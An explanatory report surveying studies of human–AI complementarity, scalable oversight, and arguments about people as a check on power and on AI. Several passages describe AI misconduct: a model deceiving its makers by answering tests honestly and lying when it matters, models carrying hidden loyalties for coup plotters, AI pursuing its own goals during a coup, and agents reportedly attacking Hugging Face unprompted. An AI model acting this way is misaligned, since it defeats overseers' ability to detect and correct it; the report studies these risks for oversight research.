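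People may also need practice and feedback to learn when to override an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and notes that most of the experiments did little to help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiments that gave such feedback had better results, though this finding is tentative.

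### Pooling separate answers

The clearest success for mixed groups comes from a study in which physicians and language models diagnosed cases without advising one another. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 diagnoses from physicians. Five language models each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case. A program then matched different names for the same disease and combined the lists.

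A diagnosis scored 1 point if it came first on a list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and each score was multiplied by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases. If a physician lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, while a model lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism, then with both weights set to 1, pulmonary embolism gets 1.5 points in total, heart failure 1 and pneumonia 0.5. The combined list puts pulmonary embolism first, although the model ranked it second.

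Four of the five models did better than the average physician, yet adding one physician improved every model's results. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55 to 65 per cent. When both were wrong, two models chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did.

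#### Why advice can fail where pooling works

Pooling keeps the physician's mistakes separate from the model's because she answers without seeing its list. Seeing the model's advice can change her answer, sometimes for the worse. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who saw a model's advice corrected between 35.4 and 47.2 per cent of the diagnoses they had first got wrong, but also abandoned some correct ones. A hospital that records only the diagnosis made after advice cannot tell what the physician would have said alone.

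Zöller and colleagues calculated the weights from past accuracy, whereas a physician advised by a model must decide in each case how far to trust it. A confident explanation or automation bias may sway her, and she may not know how often the model is right.

Pooling also works better when there are many possible answers, because wrong diagnoses scatter over many diseases while correct ones agree. One person and one AI answering a yes-or-no question don't have this advantage. If their weights are fixed, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the pair is exactly as accurate as that judge alone. To do better, the organiser needs more judges or a way to tell which of the two to believe on each question.

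The size of the benefit in hospitals is uncertain. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many easy ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Newer ones presumably miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians would have fewer mistakes to correct.

A hospital also couldn't ask five physicians about every patient. Zöller and colleagues mention asking a second physician only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. This would take less of physicians' attention, but if the first physician confidently made the same mistake as the models, no second physician would see the case.

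### How people lost their part in chess

As AI improves, the person's contribution can shrink even if she gets no worse. If the AI's errors in the house example halved while hers stayed the same, she would go from *h* = 2 to the equivalent of *h* = 4, where she adds nothing. This kind of change has happened in chess.

The New Atlantis recounts that in the early 1990s Garry Kasparov found that chess programs were becoming dangerous opponents, but that their ugly play was of little use for serious training. Later, people and programs teamed up in what players called freestyle or centaur chess. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually contributed little chess judgement, but decided which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice.

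Programs eventually became so strong that having a person choose between them no longer made sense. The choice became useful again when programs that worked on quite different principles appeared, but by 2024 a program was making it. The blog post gives no measurements, so it doesn't establish when people stopped helping.

Statistical comparisons can't date the change precisely either. In 2013, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a new program, Stockfish 4, to compare how well freestyle teams and computers alone played. An earlier comparison by the same author had used Rybka 3, which might have been biased because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. The last PAL/CSS freestyle tournament the paper studied had taken place five years before, so it had to compare those teams partly with newer and stronger machines.

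In chess, a program can learn which engine to trust from huge numbers of games with clear results. A police force or hospital gets much less feedback, and its problems keep changing, so people may keep the job of choosing between systems for longer. But choosing whom to believe also involves prediction, and an AI could become better at it than the person.

### Checking AI with AI's help

People who oversee an AI often can't check its work unaided, so researchers have tried giving them AI assistants, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight. If the assisted people judge no better than the assistant alone, their involvement doesn't make the check more accurate.

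Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether people and AI judge better together on a task that many companies already face. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had people check sentences by Google's Gemini for factual errors, with help from a model that searched the web. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Confirmation bias*, letting 192 people question a model about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) covered knowledge, reading and the detection of deception, and showed people the model's two most likely answers with reasons.

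The largest test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), gave 416 people 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans, biased answers and deceptive behaviour, and took the most common answer from groups of three. Some groups saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet. Others worked through parts of the question with Gemini, which filled in the parts it was confident about.

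| Test | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which the AI was least confident | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, questions on which the AI was least confident | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |

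Only the last row shows a clear advantage over the AI alone, and people were already better than the AI on those questions. The advantage in Xu and colleagues' test is less than one question out of 122.

An earlier success also looks less impressive now. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

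#### Sending the right questions to people

In Jain and colleagues' most successful design, people judged only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave the most common verdict. This share was 62 per cent or lower for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these, and people's majority verdict was right on 71.3 per cent. Because the 280 sentences were about 15 per cent of the total, this 10.8-point advantage raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

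Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when people also saw the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The researchers chose the 62 per cent limit because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences, which probably makes the figures a little too high. But a range of other limits also gave better results than the AI alone.

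In a later round, people with more practice were right 82.7 per cent of the time without help, up from 75.1 per cent. Showing them evidence no longer improved their judgement, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. People still improved on the AI when they judged the uncertain sentences without help.

Shi and colleagues could not repeat this success across their wider set of tasks, although there was more to gain. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. People's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60, so a person was a better partner for a model than the other model was.

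The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each, the combined judgement averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges. The main difficulty was that a model's confidence was too weak a guide to whether it was right. When one of Sonnet's correct answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement within the human groups was an even weaker guide, at 64 per cent.

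Xu and colleagues had found the same problem on a smaller scale. Choosing between people's answers and the model's based on confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, although people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of all questions.

#### Help that hides the AI's mistakes

AI assistance can raise people's average accuracy while making them less useful as a check on the AI. In Shi and colleagues' test, unaided groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw its suggestions were right on 20.6 per cent. With Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People improved on the questions the models got right, but those answers didn't need correcting.

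The suggestions were a poor safeguard even when they included the correct answer. On a test of AI deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't just following it. They may have found the same wrong answer plausible, or its explanation more persuasive.

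The loss matters most for dangerous actions. Unaided groups recognised 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans, while groups helped by Sonnet recognised 81.2 per cent and those helped by Gemini 84.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the groups may explain some of these results. Their assistants also had no web search, unlike the models they used for comparison on some factual questions.

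A debate might make an AI's mistakes easier to see, because a second AI has a reason to point them out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known technologies. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, but did not improve among those who questioned a single AI arguing for one side. When judges were grouped and their votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

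These are gains over unaided people, and asking GPT-5.2 directly would have been a much easier way to get accurate answers. The researchers also tested it as a judge, and it was right 84.9 per cent of the time before it read any debate. Its score is only roughly comparable with the human scores, because the researchers had balanced the human groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken view of the topic.

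Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of an overseer. Jain and colleagues warn that an AI able to deceive its makers might answer test questions honestly and lie only when it mattered. A person who doesn't improve average accuracy might still be worth having if she can catch deception that an AI assistant misses. Shi and colleagues' data give this some support, because the share of questions that people got right and the model got wrong was relatively large for deception. She would have to form her own view before seeing the assistant's, or it could lead her into the same mistake.

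### Questions without an answer key

These experiments all score answers against a key, and the condition *r* < *a*/*h* also assumes a true value that both judges can get wrong. It applies to the cost of a new swimming pool or the number of people who will use it. If residents don't improve an AI's estimates, the town can reasonably leave the estimating to the AI. But the condition doesn't determine whether the town should prefer a pool to a library. If a model predicts residents' votes correctly 95 per cent of the time, the other 5 per cent are errors by the model rather than by the residents.

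Jain and colleagues observe that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. In the formula, *h* would be zero and the person would get all the weight, however good the AI was. That result comes entirely from treating the person's choice as the right answer, and the formula doesn't show when that is justified. Many decisions involve both preferences and facts. A resident who votes for the pool because she thinks it will cost nothing to run is wrong about a fact, and an AI could correct her without choosing for her.

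Test writers have to decide where to draw this line. Shi and colleagues included 800 questions that they class under alignment and values, each with a reference answer. A participant who disagreed with that answer was marked wrong, so the accuracy scores of both people and AI depended on whose answers were used as the reference.

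## People as a limit on concentrated power

A person whose judgment is no better than an AI's can still restrain the AI's owner by refusing an order, leaking it, going on strike or resigning. Buterin feared in 2023 that an army of robots would remove this check, and since 2025 several writers have developed the argument in more detail.

### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

The warning rests on four premises:

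1. Holding power over a country takes a great deal of work.
2. People have had to do most of that work, and many will stop if a ruler demands something bad enough.
3. AI systems will become able to do the work instead.
4. Those systems will obey whoever controls them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the first two in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wrote that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons was that a drone army would need too few "fingers on the button" to operate it. In March, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported a starker version of this fear. Later in the year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote only that professionally trained people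 are more likely than a fully automated army to object to unlawful orders.

According to Business Today, US forces have reportedly used language models in Venezuela and the Middle East to process intelligence, a job that used to take large teams of analysts. With fewer analysts seeing the material, fewer people might leak it. But ten million drones also need factories, spare parts and repairs. Until robots can provide these, automation moves the check on power from soldiers to technicians, who can also refuse.

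*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could get AI systems to obey it. A head of state might openly deploy systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company might hide a loyalty in a model that the army later buys. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup and break into their opponents' computers. The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, inspect them for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones.

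A model that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the lost protection. But if one model runs ten thousand machines, they will probably all refuse or all obey, and whoever can retrain that model can change how all of them behave by changing one file.

The plotters would also be taking a risk. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, with few people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could use the coup to pursue those goals.

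#### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a plot, a hostile AI or one decisive breakthrough. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people a say in what these institutions do. As each institution replaces people with AI, it has less reason to listen to them. The losses also reinforce one another, because people who earn little have less money to defend their political rights.

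If people produce 80 per cent of a country's output, a strike by half of them cuts output by 40 per cent. If they produce only 5 per cent, the same strike cuts it by 2.5 per cent, and the government can wait until the strikers run out of money. Amodei similarly thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole.

That dependence may be weaker than he suggests. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments spend heavily on them because they and their relatives vote. Norway became rich from oil, which takes few workers to extract, and stayed democratic. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to staff the police and the army. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when citizens lose some of their economic leverage, but citizens have not yet lost nearly all of it in any country.

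*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume, sometimes implicitly, uninterrupted technical progress. If people saw that they were losing influence, they might interrupt that progress while they still could. But they would have to notice in time, which is harder when the loss is gradual.

### Why it matters which jobs people keep

So far the check has been people saying no to a ruler. Shovelain and Mckernon, in *Keep humans in the loop*, argue that people also restrain systems that nobody controls. They discuss destructive competition, in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. For example, countries may cut business taxes to attract each other's firms, until all of them have lower taxes than they want. Shovelain and Mckernon think such competition would be worse without people in it, because people feel for those they deal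 with. A worker may object to a dangerous shortcut, and a manager who has to face the worker may listen.

Automation therefore does more harm in some jobs than in others. Shovelain and Mckernon picture a system as a network in which each person is a point and each working relationship is a line. They advise automating the jobs of people at the edge, who have only one working relationship, before those of well-connected people whose removal would split the network.

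In an office that pays disability benefits, for example, a typist who enters forms deals only with her supervisor, so replacing her with software cuts off nobody else. A caseworker talks to 200 claimants and reports to the officials who set the rules. If software replaces him, the officials may never hear from anyone who has watched a claimant go without heating. Shovelain and Mckernon would then force a connection between claimants and officials, for instance by guaranteeing that claimants can reach a person. For military use, they consider remote-controlled drones preferable to fully autonomous ones, even for people who dislike both.

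Shovelain and Mckernon claim only that people limit the worst outcomes. They offer no measurements, and the claim is hard to test without a comparable system that has no people in it. Their own examples also count against it to some degree, because people filled every role when countries undercut each other's taxes and when American cities competed to host Amazon's second headquarters.

The advice to automate jobs that involve few contacts needs correcting if the aim is to restrain a ruler. Two officers in a missile bunker deal with hardly anyone, so their jobs look like good candidates for automation, but a launch may depend on both of them. A person's power to restrain a ruler depends on how much fails when that person refuses, and someone with very few contacts can have a great deal of it.

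### When people refused and when they obeyed

Several coups have failed because too few people would cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Civil servants ignored Kapp, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted the special-forces unit Alpha to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

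One man's refusal may achieve much less. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him and later imprisoned him, and in June the army shot its way into the city.

Other people have obeyed without being forced to. In July 1942, a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders to shoot the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów, in occupied Poland. As Christopher Browning recounts in *Ordinary Men* (1992), the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the rest killed some 1,500 people that day.

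People seem more likely to refuse an order when they expect others to refuse with them. Fear of punishment doesn't explain the difference, since Xu risked prison and the policemen at Józefów had permission to refuse. The Berlin officials knew that the whole city was on strike, and Alpha's officers could see that other units were wavering. They also had reason to think that the plotters might lose and that anyone who had fired on the crowd would stand trial. The policemen at Józefów served a government that seemed to be winning, and a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades. They had also heard for years that their victims were enemies, though the soldiers in Beijing fired even on fellow citizens.

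Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s also suggest that companions influence whether people obey. He told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 went on to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only 4 of 40 did. But when another person pressed the switch and the participant did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Critics doubt that all the participants believed the shocks were real, and soldiers may behave differently from people in a laboratory. Even so, the last result is worrying for any arrangement in which a person approves targets on a screen and a machine does the killing.

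Officials who can stop a tyrant by refusing to cooperate can also stop a lawful government. When Kapp's troops marched on Berlin, most of the army's commanders refused to defend the elected government. The value of refusal as a check on power therefore depends on what officials are willing to refuse.

### One operator or ten thousand soldiers

Suppose a president orders his forces to clear a square of peaceful protesters. In one country the force consists of 10,000 armed machines, which wait for a single operator's approval. In another it consists of 10,000 soldiers, and the operation fails if more than a fifth of them refuse. If people decide independently, the order goes ahead this often:

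| Chance that any one person refuses | One operator | One operator, whom the president can replace twice | 10,000 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 99.9 per cent | Practically always |
| 30 per cent | 70 per cent | 97.3 per cent | Practically never |
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 78.4 per cent | Practically never |

Both countries have a human in the loop, but the president of the first needs only one willing person and can keep looking, while the president of the second needs 8,000 willing people at once.

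The first row shows the weakness of relying on the number of soldiers. A large force makes it nearly certain either that an order fails or that it is carried out, so it protects people well against orders that many soldiers find abhorrent but not at all against orders that only one in ten would refuse. The victims at Józefów would have been no safer if the force had been ten thousand similar men instead of five hundred.

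Soldiers also watch one another, which makes the outcome less predictable than the table suggests. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978, using the example of a riot. The same reasoning applies to refusal. Suppose that among a hundred soldiers, one refuses whatever the others do, another refuses once he has seen one refusal, a third once he has seen two, and so on. The first man's refusal sets off all the others. But if the soldier who needed to see one refusal is replaced by one who needs to see two, the first man refuses and nobody follows. A ruler can therefore prevent a mutiny by transferring a few people, or just by hiding early refusals from the rest.

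Leaking a plan takes far fewer people than blocking it by refusing to obey. If each person who knows of an illegal plan has one chance in a thousand of exposing it, a plan known to one operator will almost certainly stay secret, but one known to 10,000 soldiers will almost certainly get out. A large force can therefore be useless for a plot that depends on surprise, even if its members would obey.

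Amodei's proposals would give more people a say without restoring the need for ten thousand soldiers. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Where armies have them, he suggests that a court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or that designers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. If the president's order also needs the approval of a judge he can't replace, and she has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the order goes ahead at most 70 per cent of the time, however many operators he tries. An off switch protects less than a required approval, because a judge with an off switch has to learn of the attack and act before it is over.

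### Who the people in the loop are

The president could also choose his operator for loyalty. Rulers have long filled their guards with relatives and believers, but until now they couldn't staff a whole state that way. Suppose one adult in a thousand would carry out any order. A country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 such people. A regime that needs half a million soldiers and police would have to rely mostly on others, but one that needs only 5,000 drone operators could fill every post ten times over.

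AI could help a regime find loyal operators. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a government could record conversations in public places on a huge scale and have AI work out the loyalties of most citizens. AI would then both reduce the number of people a ruler needs and make them easier to select. Selecting for loyalty would be harder if separate institutions appointed the operators, or if they were chosen by lot from everyone qualified. Both methods give up some control over quality, and a determined president would probably attack the appointment rules first.

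The people who oversee an AI can themselves be the danger. Requiring human approval of every step wouldn't restrain the board of five that Buterin feared in 2023, because its members would be the ones approving. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he took this danger as seriously as the risk that AI kills everyone. Amodei wants checks on companies as well as governments, and notes that the East India Company took on many of the powers of a state.

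His own company has set limits of this kind. Business Today reports that Anthropic will not let customers use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. A supplier can refuse, much as a soldier can, and its refusal covers every machine that runs its model. But a government can turn to another supplier, and the decision to refuse rests with a few executives, who could change their minds.

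Citizens also gain little if several rival powers each have their own AI. Amodei describes a world split between autocracies that repress their own people and cannot defeat one another. AI in that world would be decentralised among states, but a citizen who wanted to resist would still face a single owner of AI in their own country.

### If everyone has powerful AI

The main argument against giving citizens powerful AI of their own, which would seem to solve that problem, is that some of them would use it to kill. According to *The Adolescence of Technology*, mass killing takes both motive and ability, and the two rarely occur together. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. A model that guided him through each step would remove that protection.

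Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, wants to kill on that scale, and that one in ten thousand has the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 800, and safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of them would leave eight.

Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The company added filters that detect and block answers about such weapons, and these account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. He fears that competitors will drop such filters to save money. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave them out.

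Amodei concedes that people who could carry out such an attack may still not attempt it, since it would take months of patience and might infect the attacker. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk over several years is serious. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to get rules that mainly hold back open models. Amodei rejects the charge. Anthropic would gain from such rules, which is a reason to want independent measurements, but its interest doesn't make the biological argument wrong.

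#### Buterin's reply

Buterin proposes to counter misuse with a programme of defensive technology, including cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. Amodei supports much the same biological measures but expects less from them, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to detect it and then vaccinate or treat huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up if they invest enough. Buterin's answer is therefore weaker for biology than for software, and biology is where Amodei thinks wide access would do the most harm.

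Buterin also has to explain why power would stay dispersed once people had spread it, a difficulty he raised himself in the interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI developer's capability doubles each year, a developer with a 10 per cent lead still has that lead after ten years. But if each developer's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, the lead widens. By the time the follower is five times as capable as at the start, the leader is 83 per cent ahead. By the time the follower is ten times as capable as at the start, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. A sudden breakthrough could widen the gap even faster. In either case, giving everyone the same models today wouldn't prevent one developer from dominating later.

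*Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, which a16z posted on 9 April 2026, presents a debate between Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon. Their topics included whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits. Verdon runs the computing company Extropic and helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that opposes slowing AI down and sees central control as a greater danger than speed. Buterin also fears central control, but he disagreed with accelerationism in 2024 on the grounds that some ways forward lead to disaster, so people must choose which technologies to speed up.

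#### Barak on safety and central control

In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, responds to the case for central control. He accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people and that larger data centres push towards concentration, but denies that this settles who should be in charge. To the argument that safety requires control by a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI, he answers that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy era, but he thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He wants safeguards based on evidence about the risks and what works, and doesn't aim for perfect safety.

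Barak writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he includes AI itself, however good its character. He says he agrees with much of Amodei's programme, but this position conflicts with Amodei's aim of having a coalition of democracies gain a large enough lead in AI to contain autocracies. He distrusts the idea that the good side must win first and share power afterwards, and compares it to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

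His historical comparison is weaker for biological weapons than for spies. A government that overlooks a few spies can recover, but it may not recover from one engineered epidemic. He also says developers must build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but he doesn't explain how.

Spreading power can mean letting each person do more alone, as when everyone has a capable model at home. It can also mean making dangerous acts depend on many people's cooperation, as when an army consists of soldiers who can refuse orders. Wide access to AI gives citizens some means of resisting a ruler, but it also lets a murderer do without the skilled accomplices he would once have needed, any of whom might have reported him. Requiring many people's cooperation restrains both the ruler and the murderer.

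Making a virus still usually requires other people's help, because most people who want a long stretch of DNA have to order it from a company. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Each could have refused, but US federal law didn't require them to check what they were making.

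## Whether human judgement deserves the last word

People may deserve the last word because they judge well, or because they are entitled to decide even when they judge badly. A patient can refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly recommends, because it is her body. An air-traffic controller has no such right to send two planes to the same runway, so he has the final say only as long as it makes passengers safer.

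Either ground could justify tying AI to people, but evidence that people judge worse than AI would damage only the first.

### How well people judge

People often judge similar cases very differently. In 2007 the legal scholar Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues reported that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Psychologists call this variation "noise" and distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. The order of cases can also affect decisions. Daniel Chen and two other economists found in 2016 that American asylum judges were less likely to grant a request if they had granted the previous one, an effect that changed up to 2 per cent of decisions.

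Averaging many people's judgements cancels much of the noise, but each asylum seeker gets only one judge. An algorithm would treat two identical applicants alike, although any bias it had would affect every applicant.

Green's survey found that judges who depart from risk scores typically make worse decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this judge by judge, using bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 onwards. An algorithm recommended whom to release before trial, and judges could override it. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can use the records of lenient judges to estimate how the people detained by strict ones would have behaved.

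Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would miss their court date or commit a crime. A judge who detains 100 of the 1,000 at random will stop about 20 of the 200 and jail about 80 people who would have appeared in court and committed no crime.

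Angelova and colleagues also found that the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court could let only these judges override the algorithm, once they had handled enough cases to show that their record wasn't luck. That would improve decisions, but nine judges in ten would lose their veto, and Buterin's argument depends on many people having a say.

Judges may also consider who will get the blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes when they could point to the algorithm. If so, some of the harshness of unaided judges comes from fear of criticism rather than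 from anything they know about the defendant.

A human veto can also make decisions less fair. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation protects minorities by leaving less room for human prejudice. Zarsky suggested that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it can rely on those officials to favour it. The philosopher John Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own prejudices into an algorithm. He does think careful designers could reduce those prejudices, which is harder to do with several hundred judges.

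### Correcting a machine in time

The power to overrule a machine is of little use if the machine has finished before anyone understands what it is doing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human criticism of fast machines might come long after it was relevant. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

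Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the factory's owner has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A machine that learned strategy from war games, for example, might win on points even though the nation didn't survive.

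He also described the reverse problem, in which the process is much slower than the person. An individual scientist sees only a small part of the development of science, so can't easily tell whether it is serving human ends. Voters would have the same trouble if people lost influence to AI over 50 years.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher known for a program that learned to play checkers, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of his answer. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

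Samuel's claim doesn't answer the warning about speed, because the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Wiener had also pointed out that checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of learning, so a programmer's rules could lead to moves the programmer hadn't foreseen. The claim fits today's models even less well, since developers train them instead of specifying their rules. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without OpenAI telling them to.

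In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) thought events had proved him right and that Wiener's fears were "largely unjustified". That was a fair verdict on the computers of 1981. But Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 partly because he wrongly expected computers to remain severely limited.

Samuel's view is more useful as a claim about responsibility. If a machine's purposes come from people, people have to answer for what it does and can't defend a decision by saying that the computer made it.

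### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should keep some decisions even if computers could make them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy this way. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He thought people acquire judgement by having a body, growing up among others and knowing loneliness or shame from experience. His colleague John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum answered that even if a computer reached the right verdict, it would do so on a basis nobody should accept.

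Later evidence weakens this as a claim about accuracy. The bail judges had the human experience Weizenbaum called for, yet most of their overrides were no better than chance. Language models have also learned a great deal from what people have written about loneliness and shame.

The argument is stronger if it concerns what a defendant is owed. She may want to be sentenced by someone who could imagine being in her place, and who has to live with having sent her to prison. But a tired judge who simply follows the score doesn't give her that, and if an accurate algorithm would have released her, she may well prefer the algorithm.

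### The right to decide

Making good decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to make them. If a company seized a town's water supply and charged fair prices, it would still have no right to the water. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) point out that there is a large literature on when automated decisions are fair, and they treat the legitimacy of those who control the systems as a separate question.

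Danaher defines legitimacy as the property a public body must have to rightfully exercise authority over people's lives. Danaher thinks it depends on both the body's results and how it reaches its decisions, while some philosophers think only the results matter and others think only the process does. A court that tortured witnesses to get at the truth would be illegitimate even if its verdicts were accurate, and so would a court that treated everyone courteously but kept reaching disastrous verdicts.

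His argument against "algocracy", or government organised by algorithms, has two premises: legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concludes that algocracy threatens legitimacy even if its results are good.

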